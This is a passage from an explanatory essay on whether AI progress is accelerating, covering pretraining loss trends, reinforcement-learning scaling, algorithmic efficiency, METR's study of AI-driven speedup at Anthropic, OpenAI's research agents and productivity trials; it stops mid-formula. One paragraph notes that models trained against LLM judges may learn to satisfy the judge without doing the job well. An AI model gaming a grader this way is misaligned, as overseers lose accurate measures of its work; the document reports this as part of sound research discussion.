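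The research firm SemiAnalysis offered a different explanation, which Understanding AI found persuasive: Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, but Anthropic had used it to generate training data and to judge the answers of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If it could move most of the large model's ability into the small one, it had little reason to sell the large one. Big models would then be absent because of the cost of running them, not because scaling had failed.

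Capabilities kept improving after the reports. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had begun rising faster in April 2024, half a year before the reports, and Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning produced the speedup, gains from pretraining might still have stalled, and for two years outsiders had no good way to check.

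### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper tracks OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards using log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the Chinchilla formula.

Raschka (2026) explains how perplexity is calculated in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester gives the model part of a text and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The average over all tokens is the log-perplexity. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the values would be 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here 2.9, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.9 equally likely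 tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI took these measurements on internal code that it had kept out of training, so they aren't comparable with the Chinchilla losses, which were measured on ordinary text.

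The series gives some support to the reports of 2024. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what the company did after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, the model that news reports had called Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was larger and scored better. Scaling therefore still lowered the loss when OpenAI tried it, which fits SemiAnalysis's account better than the idea of a technical wall.

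Progress in pretraining then sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series, excluding an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take less than six months. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work.

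How much progress the drop represents depends on E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and OpenAI doesn't know what E is for its code. The Chinchilla exponents give a rough idea of how much E matters, though they come from other models and other text. Moving from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about three times as much effective compute if E were zero, 19 times as much if E were 0.5, and about 3,500 times as much if E were 0.7. As the loss approaches E, each equal drop takes much more compute, so the line could flatten while the models were still improving a lot.

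There are also doubts about the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a model with a log-perplexity of 0.90 would score 1.00 without getting worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this change, it could have hidden some progress before 2025, but it is a poor explanation for the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

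A larger share of code in the training mix could explain part of that drop, since it would improve predictions of code more than of anything else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Microsoft has since tested one of its base models on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one competitor has made similar progress by this measure.

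Perplexity does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates these gains for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, the ECI score rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same share held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining would cut progress from 15 points a year to about 8, roughly the pace before 2024.

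### Returns to reinforcement learning

Those 8 points assume that reinforcement learning keeps paying off. The most thorough public test is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and recorded how the share of correct answers, R, changed with reinforcement-learning compute, C. An S-shaped curve described the results well:

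R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes three quarters of the gain by three times M and 90% by nine times M. Any further compute can add at most the remaining 10%. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and accurately predicted the second half.

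A power law has no such ceiling short of E. This one looks like a real barrier for a particular model and training method, but the team found several ways to raise it. Using more precise numbers in one late step of the calculation raised a small model's ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and it passed the small model's best score with about a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other proposed changes made training faster without raising the ceiling. The curve also has to flatten eventually because scores can't exceed 100%, and harder problems would show gains that these couldn't.

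The result suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements. If a developer stops improving the base model, gains from reinforcement learning will reach a ceiling, which a better base model would raise. If this holds at the frontier, Ivanov's 8 points a year would shrink over time, because the models in his sample did not rely on a frozen base for long.

Ord objects that gains from reinforcement learning are expensive. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. In those charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used on each answer. Ord estimated that a gain the size of one GPT generation would need about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. Companies had already made one increase of that size cheaply because they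 started from almost nothing.

If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a training run's cost, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. If it accounts for half, another hundredfold increase makes the whole run about 50 times as expensive. Ord also points out that a pass-or-fail result on a long attempt carries at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. Longer tasks make this worse, since the model has to do hours of work for each result.

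Ord's slopes come from early methods and from charts with no numbers on their compute axes. Khatri and colleagues show that better methods can change both the efficiency of reinforcement learning and its ceiling. METR's figures also don't yet show the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted on similar grounds. However, pretraining sped up in 2026 and could have hidden weaker returns to reinforcement learning, so Ord may still be right about that method.

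### How fast algorithms improve

Better methods could make up for limits on compute and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a gain in algorithmic efficiency as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability. A threefold gain means the same capability takes a third of the compute.

Published estimates of how quickly compute efficiency improves differ enormously, mainly because researchers hold different things fixed. If efficiency grows about 3 times a year, then after three years a fixed amount of compute can achieve what previously took 27 times as much. At 6 times a year the figure is 216, and at 60 times a year it is 216,000.

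The estimates of efficiency gains of about 3 times a year come from studies that use a single, stable test. Genewein and colleagues cite work on how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. For language models, researchers have added time to the Chinchilla formula, so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, and then fitted the yearly gain. This method covers only pretraining. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* found that the compute needed to reproduce GPT-3 fell 170-fold, with wide error bars. That would be 3.6 times a year over four years.

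*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is based on scores from many benchmarks, so it includes the gains developers make after pretraining through reinforcement learning and better data.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimates that the minimum compute needed to match a score an earlier model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The lower estimates measure a different quantity. Scher's range can include gains from training a small model on the outputs of a large one, whose compute isn't counted, and from tuning the small model for the benchmarks. The range is useful for judging how fast competitors catch up, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to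 copy, so the lower estimates are the better guide to whether the frontier can keep moving.

All of these estimates treat an efficiency gain as one number that applies to models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of 10, and estimates from the rest of the literature added a further factor of less than 10. Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with the amount of compute, so it saved little in small models but much more in large ones. Once they included this effect, they could account for a factor of about 6,900.

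Under the estimates that Genewein and colleagues use, algorithms supply a little under half of the growth in effective compute, or a little over half if the algorithmic gain is 6 times a year. If compute stopped growing, progress might therefore continue at about half speed, but it would be slower still if most of the past algorithmic gain depended on scale. Researchers would also have fewer chips for testing ideas, and good ideas may become harder to find.

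If a single design change was worth more than all the small ones together, progress depends partly on rare discoveries, and the average rate over the last decade is a poor guide to the next few years. Genewein and colleagues read the evidence differently and credit many small improvements. Pachocki expects that AI could find many new pretraining ideas in quick succession as early as 2027, since simple ones have gone unnoticed for years in the past. He supports this only with an analogy to mathematics, but machine-learning ideas, unlike proofs, need experiments.

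### The case that language models cannot reach AGI

None of the barriers discussed so far would stop progress permanently, but some researchers argue that language models lack something that more compute, data and reinforcement learning can't supply.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes one token after another. If each token has a small chance e of introducing an error, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models do recover by checking their work and going back, and METR's longest tasks require far more than 1,000 tokens.

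Reliability still lags well behind peak ability. On METR's logistic curve, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80% imply a 99% horizon of roughly 10 minutes. METR has never measured that point directly, and some of its tasks are faulty enough to make 99% unreachable. But if the whole curve kept shifting at the recent rate, doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two years after the 50% horizon did, so the reliability gap would delay progress without stopping it. However, a participant in the discussion of *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had begun to diverge after years of rising together. If they continue to diverge, the delay will be longer.

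Marcus thinks that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data but fail to generalise to others, because they don't learn explicit rules like those in a conventional program. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. The models did well up to a certain size and then failed almost completely, even when the researchers supplied the method. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to produce less reasoning.

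Critics found problems with the experiment. Solving the puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, and the models had to write out every one, so even a small chance of a mistake at each move would produce the same collapse. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. Models that had failed to list the moves could also write a short program that produced them, which suggests they knew the rule. The study showed that those models, like most people, couldn't carry out a long procedure by hand without making mistakes.

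Later results count against the general form of Marcus's claim, because the solutions to open mathematics problems that OpenAI describes can't have been in the training data. Mathematics is unusually favourable, however, because a model can check each step. LeCun's other argument concerns the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He argues that systems that learn only from text therefore miss most of what people know about how things move and what follows from an action. He wants researchers to build models that predict what happens in the world at an abstract level and use those predictions to plan.

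Counting raw data overstates what a child learns, since most of what the eye receives is repetitive. People who are blind from birth still grow up with normal intelligence. Some of LeCun's claims about text alone no longer apply to current frontier models, which also train on images and act inside software. His argument remains strongest for physical work, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

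Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical of scale than of language models. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she observes that models with about 8 billion parameters now outperform models from 2022 and 2023 with more than 170 billion. She concludes that size is an increasingly poor predictor of performance and that further gains will come from elsewhere, including models that adapt as people use them. Other researchers record the same improvement as algorithmic efficiency. It weakens the case for simply buying more chips, but it doesn't suggest that progress is ending.

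It is harder to tell from existing results whether AI can be trained to do ill-specified work. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that workers often have to figure out what needs doing, deal with other people and adjust their goals as they go. Even afterwards they may disagree about whether the job went well, which leaves reinforcement learning without a clear outcome to reward.

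Developers have begun to use language models as judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used a checklist for each medical or scientific question, had a model grade answers against it, and trained on the grades. This worked better than training on a single overall mark. The method breaks vaguely defined tasks into smaller checks, but someone has to know what belongs on the list. It also rewards whatever satisfies the judge, so a strong model may learn to do that without doing the job well.

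A new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and learning how the organisation works, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Developers work around this by giving agents notes and long records to read, which helps with facts, but it is less clear that it builds skill. Updating the parameters after release is possible, though networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that models forget much less when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning than when they imitate examples, even if they end up equally good at it. The experiments taught one new task at a time, whereas a person in an ordinary job learns hundreds in a year, mostly from a few examples each and without anyone scoring their attempts.

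## What has been observed inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to build the next ones, and both publish figures on how much this helps. The key measure is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person, a team or a research programme. A company with an uplift of 2 makes as much progress in one year as it would in two without AI. Nobody can measure a company's uplift directly, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare it with. Researchers instead estimate it from benchmark trends, usage logs, staff surveys and a few experiments, which give very different numbers.

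### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has taken the closest outside look at a laboratory so far. It studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and staff surveys. It also showed METR which employees it credited with which advances. METR interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

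METR had not expected a large speedup. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, explains that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and that progress has relied on growing compute, so a large speedup would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

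By the end of the project, most of the METR staff working on it thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's index, which has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider, presumably because the confidence interval covers only the error in fitting lines to the scores, not doubts about what the scores mean.

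The estimate relies on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

METR is confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute was still growing, but no faster than before. According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

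The 80% is AI's share of the increase in research pace, not the amount by which AI speeds up research. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes the research about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the overall pace rose by a factor of 1.3, and 2.1 times if it tripled. These figures would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

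This attribution is the weakest part of the assessment. METR could rule out training compute from the records, but the records don't separate AI's effect from the effects of better ideas, more staff or lessons learned from competitors. The economists Imas and Garicano, who point to spending and other inputs, could also be right if Anthropic spent the extra money on people, experiments and running its agents rather than on larger training runs, although they and METR would still disagree about AI's share.

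METR also looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if no bottleneck stops progress, one could still keep the pace from rising further.

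METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration could look larger than it is because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the baseline may have been slow. On the other hand, some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

### What readers have to take on trust

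METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and describe the redactions in general terms.

Readers can therefore see the index result and the reasons for doubting it, but they have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration came from AI and on the absence of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but the redacted evidence might not persuade a sceptic. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

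Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

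The reason he gives is plausible, but Anthropic also has money at stake. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company was about to hold what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and investors may pay more for a company they believe is pulling ahead. But while METR was still working on its study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of study without their cooperation.

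### Anthropic's own account

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. It based this partly on a survey of its staff. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal long before automating all of it.

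METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on other grounds, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also noted that Anthropic's case depended heavily on non-public evidence. METR's own November report depends on such evidence even more.

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because the models had saturated the best tests Anthropic had for it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticised the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust for not using its power to commission an outside review of the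 report.

METR's November finding of a doubled pace can be reconciled with the August report because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with that of a hypothetical company that had no AI. An AI uplift of about 1.7 is consistent with both findings.

The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. Naam describes the threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. An uplift of 1.7 falls just short of that, though METR's uncertainty range extends well above and below 2. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands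 against the policy.

In September Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from these figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

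However, Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at the old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The amount of work also grows, because researchers with cheap agents run checks and side experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. These raise Claude's share without saving anyone time. A reader made a similar point on Redwood Research's blog, writing that asking what fraction of the work AI does ignores how AI changes which work a company does.

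### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI has published more detail about the work its agents do. In September it announced its "research intern". Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and graded the result. The definition leaves out most of what a senior researcher does, and Help Net Security noted that OpenAI's researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

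OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous operation as one agent-workday, whether or not the agent produces anything useful. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday therefore measures operating time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output.

According to The Rundown AI, the success rates in the September post left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But they also had more compute, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

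OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own, which are shown in the upper half of the table. The lower half shows rough time horizons, calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
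| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | just under 1 hour | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is slightly longer than the 3.6 months METR finds on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, so agents got much better at completing long tasks some of the time but only a little more dependable on short ones.

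Differences between kinds of work probably explain some of this. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If agents fail at some kinds of work even when the tasks are short, their overall success rate can approach 80% only on very short tasks, though they may be reliable at other kinds.

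Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement in agents' success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. As researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the models stay the same. It will understate the models' progress if researchers respond to better models by delegating harder work.

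OpenAI also asked who had the main ideas behind its recent models. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

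Researchers complained that agents lack research taste. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. The same researchers could now build an experimental tool in one day instead of several.

These accounts describe AI as a fast assistant that has only begun to contribute ideas. They rely on staff members' recollections of who thought of what, and people may take too much credit for ideas that came out of long exchanges with a machine.

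### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate AI's ability to do research. Google published a chart like OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. He finds that the task lengths predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

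Much of that gap may come from how people measure the length of a task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times as fast as the newcomers whom METR times. A task that counts as two and a half hours on METR's scale could then count as 15 minutes in OpenAI's logs. The full tenfold correction would shrink OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to about three, which removes most of the gap but, as Naam rightly says, doesn't close it.

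A fixed 33-fold gap would also matter less than it seems, because it is only about five doublings, and at one doubling every 3.6 months agents would close it in a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The table also suggests this, since the 80% horizon grew by about a third between March and October, when at METR's pace it would have nearly quadrupled. Google has published data for only one point in time, so its data can't confirm the trend.

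This is good evidence against the idea that agents will soon run long research projects unattended. It is weaker evidence on whether they speed up research now, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of labour if a person can check its work in ten minutes but would need three hours to do the work themselves.

Checking is harder when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. People who had worked on the original papers judged and rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since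 released stronger models. Still, the agents could carry out the experiments but lacked the judgement to turn them into worthwhile research, which fits what OpenAI's staff report.

### Experiments with software developers

Outside the laboratories, researchers have been able to run controlled experiments on how much AI speeds people up. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had them list 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer. After the experiment, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

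The trial is out of date as a measure of AI, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but it remains the clearest evidence about the accuracy of self-reports. The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025), one of the METR researchers behind the trial, explains why results like this can coexist with rapid gains on benchmarks. Code succeeds on a benchmark if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainer also cares whether other people can read the code and build on it. METR later asked maintainers to review solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

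METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and probably by more than the raw data suggest. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to do that work without AI, so the study missed the tasks where AI helped most.

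METR now considers the method unreliable, partly because programmers have started running several agents at once. Suppose a programmer who used to finish one task an hour gives four tasks to four agents, and all four are done after two hours. Each task took twice as long, so a trial that times individual tasks would record a slowdown, even though the programmer got twice as much done per hour.

Field studies avoid this problem by counting what people produce over months, but the tools are not assigned at random. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. Development sped up sharply after adoption but returned to normal within a couple of months. The code stayed more complex and set off more warnings from checking tools, which slowed later work.

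MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's findings that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The extra coding therefore did not clearly lead to more software that people wanted. People still have to decide what to build, review and test it, and find users.

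Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

### Twelve times or twice?

The highest estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from Anthropic's own staff. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, wunan described an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users gave a median productivity multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3. wunan did not believe even those figures.

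| Measure at Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Pace of improvement on Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| AI's effect on the pace, if METR's 80% is right | about 1.7 |

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Correcting for the error factor of 1.5 from METR's trial would only reduce 12 to 8, so overconfidence of that size doesn't explain the difference from 1.7. The error could be far larger now, however. In early 2025 people were judging how long a familiar task took, whereas someone who directs a dozen agents has to imagine how long all their work would have taken by hand, including work that person would never have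 done that way.

The rest of the gap between the staff's estimates and METR's may exist because staff were judging their own tasks and METR was judging the whole company, so both could be right. If AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. In AI research, the slow part includes waiting for training runs, sharing a limited number of chips, and agreeing on which result to believe.

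OpenAI asked its staff a more useful version of the question. It asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would give up 40% of headcount thinks that 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without, an uplift of about 1.7 for the team's labour. The question was hypothetical and the company was different, so the match with METR's figure may be a coincidence. But it suggests that people give more sober answers when they have to say what they would give up.

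The same researchers are using agents far more than before. At list prices, the median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these sums show the volume of use better than its cost.

Differences in the tasks measured explain another part of the disagreement. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, while Naam's short horizons come from whatever researchers delegated, including vague requests and jobs that required knowledge the agent didn't have. A model can improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while barely becoming more reliable on delegated work. If that continued, Anthropic's index would keep accelerating while people still chose and judged the experiments, much as in the intermediate stage.

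An acceleration at one company also need not appear across the field. OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year, only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Yet OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents at least as eagerly as the 12-fold figure suggests Anthropic's have. Between May and October, agent time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

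One possible reason is delay, since most of that growth came after June and work done in the autumn of 2026 will mainly affect models released in 2027. A rate averaged over more than a year would also hide a recent rise. Another possible reason is that Anthropic gained ground partly by catching up, in which case its pace should slow as it runs out of competitors to learn from. If AI is the main cause, as METR believes, OpenAI's index should soon rise much faster too.

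## What growth models say about self-reinforcing progress

The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of a lasting acceleration, or it could fade as improvements get harder to find. Better machines can do more research, but if each improvement takes more work than the last, the extra research may only keep progress going at the old pace. The mathematician I. J. Good left out this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

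Economists have long used growth models to study this race between effort and difficulty. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply those models to AI. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing, and they ask when it would occur. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee it.

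### The research production function

The usual starting point is a formula for how research effort turns into better algorithms:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·R^λ

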